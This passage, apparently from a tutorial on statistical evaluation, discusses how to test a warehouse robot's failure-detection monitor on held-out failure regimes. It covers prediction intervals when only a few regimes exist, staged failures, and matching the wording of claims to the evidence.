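*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) held out outside datasets in groups instead of testing every combination, and mostly reached the same conclusions about which detectors were better. Researchers also reduce computation by trying fewer settings. Yu and colleagues trained 12 models per test instead of 60. *Moment Alignment* tries 5 settings instead of 20 and argues that the comparison remains fair because the limit applies to every method, but a method that is sensitive to its settings may lose more from a short search.

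If the engineer has to run fewer experiments, she should cut the search over settings before she cuts regimes. Fixing the settings in advance may produce a slightly worse monitor, but it keeps information about the held-out regimes from leaking into the settings. Testing fewer regimes makes the forecast less certain.

### When only two or three regimes exist

The prediction interval is of little use with very few regimes. These are the intervals for a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

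| Regimes tested | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.57 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.59 to 1 |

Someone with two or three regimes should report each score separately and, if a range is necessary, estimate the between-regime variation from similar predictors. Dividing one regime into finer ones, such as packages crushed at the corner and packages crushed at the side, adds hardly any independent evidence. Settings are better fixed in advance than tuned by an inner rotation, which is impractical because holding out one of three regimes leaves only two for training and tuning.

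The tester can still make each test more severe by holding out the regime that differs most from the others, removing related regimes and checking which simple rules would pass. The engineer could also create regimes by loosening a gripper, smearing a camera lens or putting a box in the robot's path. Staged failures may be more obvious than natural ones, so she should report them separately, but she can produce them within days and choose mechanisms that her records lack.

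### Matching the wording to the evidence

Papers often say that a predictor "generalises to unseen failures" on the strength of one held-out regime. For the warehouse monitor, this is the strongest wording that each kind of evidence would allow:

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| New episodes from the training regimes | "It detects known kinds of failure under familiar conditions." |
| One held-out regime, with settings or threshold chosen on it | "We can tune it to detect crushed packages." |
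| One held-out regime that influenced no choices | "It detects crushed packages without having trained on them." |
| The same, with close relatives also removed | "It detects crushed packages without having trained on similar failures." |
| Three held-out regimes, all passed | "It detected all three new kinds of failure we tried." |
| Twelve regimes in rotation, with no leaks | "On twelve kinds of failure, it scored 0.80 on average and 0.64 at worst. On another of the same sort, we expect between 0.57 and 1." |
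| The same, plus good results on untouched regimes | "Our forecast also held for kinds of failure that we had set aside." |
| 59 randomly chosen regimes, all passed | "We are 95% confident that it passes on at least 95% of regimes in this population." |
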